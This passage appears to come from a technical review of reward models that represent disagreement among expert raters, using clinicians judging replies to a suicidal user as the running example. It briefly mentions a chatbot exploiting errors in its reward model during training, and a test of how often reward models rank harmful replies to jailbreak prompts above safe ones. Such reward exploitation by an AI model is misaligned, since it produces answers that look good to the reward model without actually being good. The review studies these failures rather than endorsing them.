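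Clinicians could easily supply anchors by saying whether a reply is acceptable and whether it is good. Fang and colleagues instead took scores from an existing reward model, Skywork, or from two DeepSeek-V4 models that rated six qualities, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles. Each source gives a reply one score, so the anchors contain no disagreement between people. The table shows the accuracy of their reward models built on Llama 3.2 3B, using anchors from the smaller DeepSeek model.

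| Method | RewardBench, after MultiPref | PPE Preference, after MultiPref | RewardBench, after HelpSteer3 | PPE Preference, after HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Soft label | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Mean and variance | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and variance with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

The extra output brought no consistent benefit without anchors. With anchors, accuracy rose by 5 to 7 points on RewardBench but by no more than about a point on PPE Preference. Soft labels still did best on PPE Preference after training on MultiPref. Some of the gain on RewardBench probably comes from the judging model's ability to identify good answers, which is unrelated to disagreement.

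The simulations are better evidence for the method's main claim. Fang and colleagues generated artificial judgements from known means and spreads. The anchored model recovered both, whereas the models trained only on comparisons did not. The anchored model still outperformed the unanchored one when 40 per cent of the anchor labels were corrupted.

Fang and colleagues also trained a small language model against each reward model, using a larger reward model to judge the results. The majority-label model and the unanchored mean-and-variance model soon led to worse answers, which they attribute to the language model exploiting errors in the reward. The anchored versions stayed stable. The judge gives each answer a single score, so the test shows that the answers improved by one standard but not whether they suited a divided panel.

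### The first test, in 2023

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their two distributional models on an Anthropic dataset whose hidden context they knew. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. Pooling the halves hides which instruction a rater was following.

To see whether the models would pick this up, the researchers calculated the explained variance:

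$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\mathrm{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

Var(μ) measures how much the predicted means vary between answers, and E[σ²] is the average predicted variance within an answer. A low r² means that the answer's text accounts for little of the variation in its value. Doubling all the means and spreads leaves r² unchanged.

| Training data | r², mean and variance | r², categorical |
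|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both models detected the mixture without any label for it. But their r² values differ by as much as 0.26 on the same data, so an r² is informative only when compared with another from the same kind of model. It also cannot show whether unexplained variation comes from principled disagreement or carelessness. A developer with clinicians from two schools could compare the r² for each school with the r² for the pooled data. If the pooled r² were clearly lower, that would suggest that the schools judge differently.

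The researchers then gave the models pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One reply in each pair was safe and the other harmful. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful reply higher after training on both halves of the data.

| Model | Ranked by average value | Ranked by lowest 1% of values |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | not possible |
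| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 20.3% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 13.4% |

Both distributional models did worse than the standard one when the researchers ranked replies by the average of the predicted distribution, and better only when they ranked replies by the value at its bottom 1 per cent. A reply that gives harmful help looks good under one instruction and terrible under the other, so the bottom of its distribution is low. The categorical model's accuracy on ordinary requests was 66.2 per cent under either ranking rule, compared with 68.2 for the standard model. Training a standard model on harmlessness alone reduced this accuracy far more, to no better than chance, although that model preferred the harmful reply in only 3.7 per cent of cases.

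This was an early demonstration under favourable conditions. The two instructions conflict more plainly than most professional frameworks do, and the researchers scored finished replies without training a chatbot on the rewards. The result still matters for the choice of method because it shows that predicting a spread does not make a reward model more careful unless a decision rule uses the spread.

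### Finding contested pairs

A predicted spread should also help to identify contested items, which single-score models failed to do in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Their mean-and-variance model uses the strength of each preference. It treats a difference in value of less than 0.5 as a tie, from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. Training matches the predicted shares of these labels to the annotators' shares. The fixed cut-offs also set the scale, because doubling all the means and spreads would now change the predicted share of ties.

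The researchers flag a pair by comparing the gap between the two means with the two spreads. For the classifier, they instead multiply the predicted shares of 1s and 5s.

| Model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUC for contested pairs, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUC for contested pairs, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Mean and variance, 2023 loss | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
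| Mean and variance, strength of preference | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Five-category classifier | not tested | not tested | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The model that uses strength of preference detected contested pairs better than the Bradley–Terry model without losing accuracy. The 2023 loss, which ignores ties and strength, had poor accuracy here. The classifier trained on ratings detected contested pairs best. This suggests that a developer who expects experts to disagree should collect ratings as well as comparisons, even though comparisons cancel out differences in how leniently experts rate.

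An AUC of 0.65 means that a contested pair gets a higher predicted disagreement score than an agreed pair 65 per cent of the time. That is too weak for a safeguard, but may be good enough to decide which items to show to more experts. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues ranked the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, by predicted divisiveness and read the top 50. For 21 prompts, some chatbots had complied and others had refused, and another 8 could be interpreted in several ways. They did not read a random 50 for comparison, so it is unclear how much the ranking helped.

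None of these annotators were clinicians judging clinical replies. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians' disagreement in HealthBench was almost impossible to predict from the text. If that holds for other professional panels, a distributional model may correctly learn that experts often disagree but predict the same spread of scores for nearly every reply.

### How close do the predictions come to real panels?

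The most direct way to test a predicted distribution is to compare it with the scores that several people gave the same answer. Wang and colleagues did this with the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, which run from 0 to 4. They used three measures, all of which are lower when the distributions match more closely. The Wasserstein distance is the average number of points the ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If half a panel gives a 2 and half a 4, a prediction of 3 for everyone is 1 point away. Jensen–Shannon divergence and L1 distance compare the share of ratings at each score and ignore how far apart the scores are.

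| Prediction | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness: diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness: same distribution for every answer | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Helpfulness: one score per answer | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.407 |
| Correctness: diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness: same distribution for every answer | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |
| Correctness: one score per answer | 0.995 | 0.415 | 1.386 |

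The diffusion model's predictions for helpfulness were closest to the annotators' ratings on all three measures. For correctness, a baseline that predicts the same overall distribution of ratings for every answer did better than the diffusion model on two of the three.

The error of 0.8 points, which seems large on a 0-to-4 scale, is hard to interpret because the panels had only three to five members. If half of all judges would give an answer a 2 and half would give it a 4, three random judges will all give the same score a quarter of the time, putting the panel 1 point away from the true distribution. Otherwise they will split two to one, which is a third of a point away. Even a perfect prediction would therefore miss the panel's scores by half a point on average. Without larger panels, nobody can tell how much of the 0.8 comes from the model's errors.

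Wang and colleagues also checked whether the model predicts separate peaks where people disagree. For helpfulness, 37.6 per cent of the predicted distributions had separate peaks when the human ratings were at most one point apart, 55.5 per cent when they were two or more apart, and 63.2 per cent when they included both low and high scores. Separate peaks become more common as disagreement grows, but the model also often predicts them when raters agree to within a point. Ratings differed by at least two points for 43 per cent of all answers, and the figures above imply that this share rises only to about 53 per cent among answers for which the model predicted separate peaks.

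The evidence that human opinion itself has separate peaks is also weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues found separated clusters in the helpfulness ratings of 28 per cent of answers. But if a population had a single peak, with 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 per cent of judges giving scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, three judges drawn at random would leave a score between their ratings unused 40 per cent of the time. Gaps in such small panels therefore do not show that the wider group is divided into camps.

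The default histogram may also misstate how divided the experts are, because Wang and colleagues' sampling method exaggerates the influence of the text by a factor of 7. They chose that factor because it gave the best accuracy at picking winners on a benchmark (65.6 per cent, against 57.6 with a factor of 1). Only a factor of 1 is meant to sample from the distribution the model has learned.

The spread was still useful when the model could decline to choose. Accuracy on the RMB benchmark's helpfulness pairs rose from 80.8 to 88.1 per cent when the researchers set aside the 30 per cent of pairs whose two distributions overlapped most. When the model had to choose every time, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean improved the results by less than 0.4 points. The researchers trained a language model on the diffusion rewards in only one experiment. They averaged the 32 draws and the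 19 attributes into a single number, so the predicted spread played no part in the training signal. The resulting chatbot was slightly better than those trained with two ordinary reward models.

### How many experts should rate each item?

If a share s of all experts would answer yes to a yes-or-no question, the chance that m randomly chosen experts all agree is s<sup>m</sup> + (1 − s)<sup>m</sup>. For a 50/50 split, this is 2 × (½)<sup>m</sup>.

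| Experts asked | All agree if the true split is 50/50 | All agree if it is 80/20 | All agree if it is 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 68% | 82% |
| 3 | 25% | 52% | 73% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 11% | 35% |

With two graders per item, as in most of HealthBench, half of the items on which experts are evenly split look settled because both graders happen to agree. Five graders are enough to reveal nearly every even split, but more often than not they miss a view held by one expert in ten. Measuring the size of a split takes more graders than detecting it. For an evenly split item, the standard error of the observed share is 22 percentage points with five experts and 13 points with fifteen.

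These numbers affect testing more than training. A reward model can learn from thousands of items with two or three labels each, because random errors in the individual vote shares partly cancel across similar items. They do not cancel when the developer checks the model's predictions item by item, so a limited budget is better spent on a few experts for each training item and a much larger panel for a small test set.

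### Disagreement and the model's own uncertainty

A wide predicted distribution should mean that experts disagree, but a reward model can also be uncertain because it was trained on too few similar answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues intend their spread to represent only disagreement. The two sources of uncertainty call for different responses, because more labels can reduce uncertainty from lack of data, and unlimited data would eliminate it, but a 50/50 split among experts would remain.

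A common way to distinguish model uncertainty from expert disagreement is to train several reward models on different samples of the data. If their predictions have means of 2, 3 and 4 and narrow spreads, this indicates model uncertainty, which more data should reduce. If every model predicts a mean of 3 with a wide spread, expert disagreement is the more likely explanation.

Even then, all the models may be missing the same information. Suppose they cannot distinguish replies that every expert would accept from replies that every expert would reject. If the training data contains equal numbers of each, every model will predict that half the experts accept each reply, however much data it has. The same prediction would be right if experts were evenly divided over each reply. One label per reply cannot separate the two situations, because half the labels are positive in both. Labels from two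 experts per reply can, because the two experts always agree in the first situation and agree only half the time in the second.

The diffusion model is open to this problem. Its training data has only one value per attribute for each example, and the language model that reads the replies is not updated during training. Two peaks in the predicted scores may therefore mean that people disagree about a reply, or that the language model's numerical summary of it resembles those of both good and bad replies. A developer can check by having two experts independently grade each of a set of new replies with the same predicted split. If the pairs agree much more often than the split implies, it reflects the model's uncertainty rather than disagreement among experts.

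## How can a model keep each expert or school of thought separate?

A label distribution records how many experts gave each score to one reply, but not whether the same experts agreed with each other on the next. Suppose that 60 per cent of a panel accepts reply 1 and 60 per cent accepts reply 2. If the same people accept both, the other 40 per cent reject both, which suggests a school of thought with a consistent objection. If nobody rejects both, 80 per cent of the panel rejects exactly one. A distributional reward model would predict 60 per cent acceptance for each reply in either case.

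In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) objected that predicted distributions show how many people disagree, but somebody who has to act on the disagreement also needs to know who disagrees and why. For a model to learn this, the developer normally has to store every score with an identifier for the expert who gave it.

### Separate criteria are not separate experts

Developers can give a shared model a separate output, called a reward head, for each criterion, such as empathy or safety. This doesn't keep the experts separate, and neither does scoring each criterion separately before combining the scores. Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, worked out seven criteria for counselling replies with professors of social work and psychiatry. They had GPT-4o score replies on each criterion, averaged the seven scores with equal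 weight, and kept training pairs whose averages differed by at least 1 point. Two psychotherapists who judged 200 of the resulting pairs agreed with each other on 174, but the 1-point rule had already removed the close calls. Equal weighting is itself a professional judgement, since a therapist could accept all seven scores and still prefer the reply with the lower average because she cares more about safety than about autonomy.

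A small model shows the difference. Suppose that expert e scores reply a as

$$s_e(a) = b_e + w_e\,S(a) + (1-w_e)\,E(a)$$

where S(a) and E(a) are the reply's scores for safety and engagement, b<sub>e</sub> is the expert's leniency offset, and w<sub>e</sub> is the weight she puts on safety. Adler, from the earlier example, has a weight of 0.8 and no offset. Dahl, a new clinician of the same school, has the same weight but an offset of −1. Bose has no offset and a weight of 0.2. They score three new replies:

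| | Safety | Engagement | Adler | Dahl | Bose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 5 | 2 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Reply 2 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Reply 3 | 2 | 5 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.4 |

Adler and Dahl rank the replies identically, although they never give the same score. Bose ranks them in the opposite order but gives reply 2 the same score as Adler does. Someone who saw only the scores for reply 2 would therefore think Dahl was the one who disagreed.

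Heads for safety and engagement would learn the first two columns, which nobody disputes in this example. The clinicians disagree about the weights, which the developer would have to choose. A head for each clinician would learn the last three columns, in which Bose reverses Adler's order. Real clinicians also dispute the criterion scores, as the psychiatrists did over boundaries, which is another reason to record who gave each score.

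A developer can detect the weights only if some replies do better on one criterion and worse on the other. If one reply had scored 5 on both criteria, another 3 on both and the third 1 on both, Adler and Bose would have agreed on every score. To find schools of thought, the developer therefore needs some replies that are safe but cold and some that are warm but risky.

### Correcting for strictness alone

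Leniency offsets are the easiest part to estimate. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fits a straight line for each rater that converts an ordinary reward model's score into that rater's own scale. The line's offset measures how high the rater scores in general, and its slope measures how much of the scale she uses. A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, so the method pulls each line towards the average line, more strongly when the rater's line is less certain.

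Raj tested this on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100. With one line for everybody, the typical error in predicting a rating was 25.5 points. Separate lines reduced it to 23.7, and separate lines pulled towards the average reduced it to 23.3. Part of the gain remained when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores, so that part came from the offsets alone.

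A line with a positive slope can't change anyone's ranking, so the method predicted the winner of a pair exactly as often as before, 68.3 per cent of the time. The method would correct for Dahl's strictness but would not represent Bose, who would need a negative slope. Only one of the 1,394 raters received a negative slope, and it was barely below zero.

### One head per annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, gave each annotator a head of her own. A language model called BERT turns a text into 768 numbers, and each annotator has a small layer that turns those numbers into a prediction of her label. Most annotators label only some of the texts, so the training penalty adds up only the labels that exist:

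$$L = \sum_i \sum_{j \in J_i} \ell\big(y_{ij},\, f_j(h_i)\big)$$

Here h<sub>i</sub> is BERT's summary of text i, J<sub>i</sub> is the set of annotators who labelled it, f<sub>j</sub> is annotator j's head, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between that head's prediction and the annotator's label y<sub>ij</sub>. Training on each label also updates BERT, so a head benefits from texts its annotator never saw. A developer could build reward heads the same way by replacing the labels with rubric scores or comparisons.

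The researchers tried this on 27,665 social media posts that 18 annotators had checked for hate speech. They measured accuracy by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms.

| Design | F1 for the majority label | F1 for individual labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on majority labels | 57.3 | not reported | 20.5 minutes |
| A separate model for each annotator | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 minutes |
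| Shared model with one head per annotator | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 minutes |

A vote among the 18 heads predicted the majority label slightly better than a model trained on that label did. Separate models did worst on this measure, probably because some annotators gave too few labels to train a whole model.

Heads also need plenty of labels. In a second dataset, 82 annotators marked emotions in Reddit posts, but 29 of them provided fewer than 1,000 labels each. Some annotators had never marked a given emotion as present, so their heads had no positive examples of it to learn from. The design with heads beat the majority model on only two of six emotions. After the researchers dropped the annotators with few labels, it did better on four, though the ranges of results still largely overlapped.

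The variation between the heads' predictions also tracked how much the annotators disagreed about a post, but a single model trained to predict disagreement directly did about as well. A developer who only wants to find contested items therefore doesn't need separate heads. The distinctive benefit of separate heads is that they can predict who would object. The study doesn't test this well, because it doesn't report whether an annotator's own head predicts her labels better than a colleague's head does. If it doesn't, the heads haven't learned how the annotators differ.

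### Jury learning

Gordon and colleagues worked with a harder dataset, in which most of the 17,280 annotators rated only about 20 comments each for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 4. That is far too few ratings to train a separate head for each annotator, so they adapted a technique from film recommendation. Their model uses three lists of numbers, which it adjusts in training, to represent the comment, the individual annotator, and the groups she belongs to, such as her gender or political affiliation. A network combines the three lists to predict her rating, and it is trained to reduce the squared difference between that prediction and the rating she gave. The model can therefore use ratings from similar people to help predict those of an annotator who has rated few comments.

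The average error was 0.90 points for a standard model with no information about the annotator, 0.81 for a version given only the annotator's groups and 0.61 for the full model. Group membership accounts for less than a third of the full model's improvement. These groups are demographic, and psychiatrists who trained in the same tradition may well have more in common than people of the same age or gender. Still, the result is a reason not to give each school a single head and assume that it represents every member.

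The improvement may also come from some annotators being stricter than others, rather than from different views of toxicity. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a constant offset for each annotator made predictions for individuals far more accurate. They compared their model with the standard and group-only versions but not with an offset-only one, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from differences in strictness.

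The developer then chooses a jury, for example six members of one group and six of another. The model predicts each juror's rating and combines the ratings into a verdict. When Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries, the verdicts differed from the standard model's on 14 per cent of comments. Gordon and colleagues mention doctors who disagree about a scan as a possible use, but did not test it.

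### Profiles made from shared preference types

A profile can also record a rater's preferences directly. *PAL* (2024) represents each rater as a weighted mix of a few prototypes, which are typical sets of preferences learned from the data. *LoRe* (2025) similarly combines a few basic reward functions. With five prototypes or reward functions, adding an expert means estimating five weights instead of training a new head.

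Both methods require the weights to be positive or zero and to add up to 1. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, removed this restriction and split the weights into a common part and a personal part:

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

The vector e(x,y) is a fixed language model's numerical summary of question x and answer y. Each column of V is one basic reward function, w̄ holds the weights shared by all raters, and δ<sub>u</sub> is rater u's departure from them. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss over every rater's comparisons, plus a penalty that keeps the shared and personal parts small. Setting δ<sub>u</sub> to zero gives a single reward model for the whole population, which makes it easy to check whether the personal part helps.

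Allowing negative weights lets a single reward function represent two raters with opposite preferences. On artificial raters with conflicting preferences, the new model predicted 89 per cent of choices using one function. LoRe, also using one function, predicted 51 per cent, about chance, because its weights are all positive and so every rater gets the same ranking. LoRe did about as well as the new model when it had two functions, since one could be the reverse of the other.

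The important result is about real people. Eldagla and colleagues compared how well a rater's own fitted preferences predicted her choices with how well another rater's did. For the artificial raters, the rater's own were 40 percentage points better. For participants in PRISM and in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, the difference was about zero. The new model did beat the published reward model it started from by 3 points on Community Alignment, but the whole gain came from the shared part. LoRe fell 3 points below it after fitting its training data almost perfectly. (LoRe's original paper reported better results, but according to Eldagla and colleagues its developers say that a bug in the data preparation affected them.)

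A shortage of data does not fully explain this result. The Community Alignment participants had a median of 225 comparisons each, and the personal part didn't help even for those with over 250. When the researchers planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent, so the method can find a strong personal preference with that many comparisons. But they planted it in the language model's numerical summaries, so the test would not reveal whether those summaries leave out something a real person cares about, such as whether a reply assumes that the user has family nearby.

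Together with Raj's study, this result suggests that PRISM participants differ more in how they use the scale than in which answers they prefer, as far as today's models can detect. The same may not hold for clinicians, who may have firmer and more systematic views about clinical replies than the public has about chatbots in general.

Personalisation also has a different purpose. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that every user should get answers that suit her own preferences. But when a clinician grades a reply to a suicidal stranger, her profile describes what she thinks somebody else should receive, not what she would prefer as a user, so the developer can't just match her profile to the user.

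Other recent methods look for groups. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) clusters raters and fits one reward model to each cluster, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) trains models on clusters of annotators of subjective texts. *PrefMoE* (2026) contains several reward modules and learns which to use for each example. In simulated control tasks, its advantage over a model without such modules was negligible with 10 annotators and substantial with 100, so it may help little with a panel of three psychiatrists.

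A developer who already knows which school each expert belongs to could skip the clustering and add a third term to the decomposition by Eldagla and colleagues. An expert's weights would then be the sum of the shared weights, her school's departure and her own departure. This would keep schools separate without treating their members as identical.

### Coherent viewpoints from anonymous votes

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, try to recover separate viewpoints without knowing who cast which vote. They train an ensemble, a set of reward models that each have a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that favour an answer equals the share of people who prefer it. If seven out of ten experts prefer answer 1, models with a total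 weight of 0.7 should score it higher. For an approximate match, they require that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{p} - p^{\star})^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

where p̂ is the ensemble's share for an answer, p* is the population's share, and the average runs over questions and pairs of answers.

They prove that a small ensemble can be enough however many people it has to represent. A simple version of the argument picks k people at random and gives the ensemble each one's exact reward function with equal weight. On a pair where a share p of the population prefers answer 1, the expected squared error is

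$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}$$

With 25 functions this is at most 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points. The proof shows that such an ensemble exists but doesn't give a way to find it. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single question with known vote shares.

The first reward model is trained on the vote shares and each later one on the error that remains, with all the weights readjusted after each addition. Ensembles of eight models were built this way on four datasets and compared with the best possible single model that always sides with the majority. Ensembles of two to four models already had lower error than that model on every dataset.

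That comparison sets a low bar. On a pair where a share p sides with the majority, the single model's error is (1 − p)², while a model that always predicts an even split has an error of (p − ½)². The difference is

$$(1-p)^2 - \left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = \tfrac{3}{4} - p$$

Always predicting an even split therefore beats the single model whenever the average majority is below 75 per cent. The average majority was 63 per cent in MultiPref and 74 per cent in HelpSteer2. An equally weighted ensemble of any reward model and its exact opposite would always predict an even split, so it would beat the single model on both datasets without having learned anything. The results on the other two datasets, with average majorities of 76 and 84 per cent, are better evidence. However, AI models supplied the scores in the first of these, and the ensemble for the second, a set of Reddit summaries, had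 the most similar members. A reward model trained on soft labels would have been a fairer baseline, since it can predict a 60/40 split directly.

Even a perfectly calibrated ensemble may not contain any expert's actual viewpoint. Suppose experts split evenly on two questions, each with a cautious reply and a warm one. One ensemble could have a model that favours caution both times and a model that favours warmth both times. Another could have one model that favours caution only on the first question and one that favours it only on the second. Both ensembles match the votes exactly, and telling which is right would require knowing which expert cast each vote. Halpern and colleagues accept this, and look for any ensemble that matches the votes rather than trying to recover the true one. That may be good enough for offering users a range of answers, but it isn't enough evidence for a developer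 to label one of the models "safety-first".

They also show how to remove outliers, meaning reward models that disagree with the population far more than the best single model would. They intend this to protect against extreme views, but a school that one clinician in ten belongs to might look like an outlier too. The theorem that limits how much weight outliers can have gives little protection on divided data. In MultiPref, even the best single model disagrees with a random annotator at least 37 per cent of the time. With ε at 0.01, the theorem could then limit only models that disagree with people more than 100 per cent of the time, which is impossible.

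### When a dissenting expert looks unreliable

Some methods use experts' identities to decide how far to trust each of them. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, train one reward function R for everybody and multiply the score difference by a trust value α<sub>k</sub> for each expert k:

$$P_k(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k (R_1 - R_2)}}$$

If α<sub>k</sub> is positive, the expert tends to choose the answer with the higher reward. If it is near zero, her choices look random and have little influence. If it is negative, she tends to choose the one with the lower reward, and the method learns from her choices as if they were reversed. The model learns R and the trust values together.

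This makes sense when there is one correct reward and some judges are careless or malicious. When judges belong to different schools of thought, it can turn dissent into support for the majority. Suppose Bose compares replies alongside Adler, Dahl and a third clinician from their school. The reward function will follow the three, who prefer reply 1 to reply 3, and the method will give Bose a negative trust value. When she then chooses the warm reply over the safe one, the method will count her choice as further evidence for the safe one.

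The data cannot show which side is right. Reversing the sign of R and of every trust value leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so a solution that gives Adler's school positive trust and Bose negative trust is as good as one that does the opposite. Hosseini and colleagues choose between them by starting training in a way that favours the larger side. In simulations, the method found the correct reward in all 200 runs with three reliable experts and one adversary, but in none with one reliable expert and three adversaries. On a clinical panel, whoever recruits the experts therefore determines which school is treated as adversarial.

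Real schools seldom disagree about everything, and the three psychiatrists' scores tended to rise and fall together, so the method would probably give a minority clinician a low trust value more often than a negative one. In the simulations, an adversary who gave wrong answers only some of the time lost influence, while the method reversed the choices of one who gave them consistently. An expert who consistently applied a minority framework would therefore fare worse than one who wavered. This makes the method better suited to questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a stated drug dose is correct, than to questions about what a clinician should prioritize.

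### Who has been modelled so far

| Source | Whose judgements | What the method separates |
|---|---|---|
| Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues | 18 and 82 annotators of social media posts | People |
| Gordon and colleagues | 17,280 annotators of online comments | People and demographic groups |
| Raj | 1,394 PRISM participants | People's use of the scale |
| Eldagla and colleagues | 1,029 PRISM and 200 Community Alignment participants, plus 60 artificial raters | People |
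| Halpern and colleagues | Annotators in three datasets, AI models in a fourth | Unnamed viewpoints |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Simulated experts | Trust in each expert |
| Zhang and colleagues, on counselling | GPT-4o, with two psychotherapists checking 200 pairs | Criteria |

None of these studies fitted separate reward heads to clinicians, let alone to several clinicians from each of several schools. In the closest experiment, Lin and colleagues had a small language model imitate individual experts, but those experts judged business proposals.

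Existing clinical datasets would not fill the gap. HealthBench averages about 327 judgements per physician, or roughly 10 for each of its 34 criteria if they were spread evenly, which is very little data for training a head. The three psychiatrists all graded the same answers, which makes them easier to compare, but only one represented each school.

### What an expert panel has to provide

If a school has only one expert on the panel, no method can separate that expert's own views from the school's. Suppose the panel as a whole weights safety at 0.5 and Bose, the only member of her school, weights it at 0.2. The difference of −0.3 could come entirely from her school, entirely from her, or half from each. All three explanations fit Bose's scores equally well, but for the next clinician from her school they predict weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.35 respectively. Only scores from a second member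 of the school can help decide between them, and even two members give a crude estimate of how much colleagues in the same school vary.

Experts also have to grade some of the same replies. If Adler averages 4.0 on her hundred replies and Bose averages 3.0 on a different hundred, Bose may be a point stricter or her replies may be a point worse. A language model given both sets can help by recognising similar replies, but it can only estimate how good they are. Hosseini and colleagues' proof that the solution is unique, apart from the direction and scale of the reward, requires comparisons that link all the items and shared comparisons that link all the experts. The links can form a chain, so Adler and Conti need no items in common if each shares some with Bose. The method still worked in their robot experiments, where simulated experts labelled separate sets of pairs, but the proof doesn't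 cover that case.

The number of replies that experts need to grade in common depends on how noisy their grades are. If each expert's score for the same reply has a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two experts' scores has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points. With twenty shared replies, the gap in their leniency could be estimated with a standard error of 0.32 points, and with fifty, 0.20. A sensible design would have every expert grade the same fifty or so replies, including some that trade safety against engagement, and divide the rest among the experts.

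The common core is also useful when a new expert joins. Her first few grades say little about how strict she is, so the estimate should start near the panel's average and move towards her own grades as they accumulate. Raj's method gives her own estimate the weight

$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

where τ² is the variance between raters and V is the uncertainty in her estimate. If experts' offsets have a standard deviation of half a point and single grades vary by 1 point, τ² is 0.25 and V is 1/n after n grades of core replies. Her own grades then get half the weight after four replies, three quarters after 12 and nine tenths after 36.

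Learning her priorities takes more data. Eldagla and colleagues fitted personal weights for 60 new participants from 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons each. These weights never performed better than the population's, and with 5 comparisons they were about a percentage point worse. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) explores an alternative where a model takes a few of the new person's comparisons as examples and infers her reward function without retraining. Whichever method a developer uses, established members should regrade part of the core from time to time, since their criteria can shift and leave old profiles out of date.

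## How is one answer chosen when the frameworks conflict?

A reward model that keeps experts or schools separate gives each reply several scores, but training needs one number to maximise, and the user receives one reply. Somebody therefore has to supply a decision rule, which turns the conflicting scores into a choice, and reasonable rules can produce different choices from the same scores.

### Four replies, three experts

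The user from the first example writes that nothing seems worth doing any more and asks not to be sent to a hotline. Suppose one expert from each of the three frameworks in the psychiatrists' study scores four new replies from 0 to 10. The scores are invented.

| Reply | Safety-first | Engagement-centred | Culturally informed | Mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 5.67 | 2 |
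| R2 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 6.00 | 4 |
| R3 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 6.33 | 5 |
| R4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.50 | 5.5 |

R3 has the highest mean score. A max-min rule, which makes the lowest score as high as possible, selects R4, although no expert ranks it first and its mean is the lowest of the four. Compared with R3, R4 scores half a point higher with two experts and 3.5 points lower with the third. Choosing R4 could be justified if a 5 meant "unsafe" and a 5.5 meant "just about safe", but otherwise R3 looks like the better choice.

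A majority vote on each pair produces no winner. R3 beats R1, R1 beats R4 and R4 beats R3, each by two experts to one. Each expert's ranking is consistent, so the cycle comes only from combining them. The Borda count ties R1, R3 and R4, which each win five of their nine comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the comparisons would give those three replies the same score, and training would leave the assistant with whatever preference it already had among them.

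The next table shows two changes to the panel that leave each original expert's preferences between the replies unchanged. In one, a second safety-first expert joins and gives the same scores as the first. In the other, the culturally informed expert scores every reply 5 points lower.

| Rule | Original panel | Second safety-first expert | One expert 5 points stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | R3 | R1 | R3 |
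| Highest lowest score | R4 | R4 | R3 |
| Pairwise majority | Cycle | R1 (ties with R3, beats the rest) | Cycle |
| Borda count | Three-way tie | R1 | Three-way tie |

The extra expert changes the outcome under every rule except max-min. A developer could prevent this by averaging within each school before averaging across schools, but would then have to decide what counts as a school. The two safety-first experts, for example, might reasonably ask for separate votes if they trained in different traditions.

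### When a 5 from one expert is not a 5 from another

Max-min has the opposite weakness. Its choice doesn't depend on how many experts share a view, but it depends heavily on how strictly each one grades, so an expert who understood the rule could get her favourite reply chosen by grading harshly. Subtracting 5 points from the culturally informed expert's scores makes hers the lowest for every reply, so the rule follows her ranking and picks her favourite, R3. Anything over half a point would have been enough for R3 to win. Taking 2 points off the engagement-centred expert's scores makes R2 win, and taking 4 off the safety-first expert's makes R1 win.

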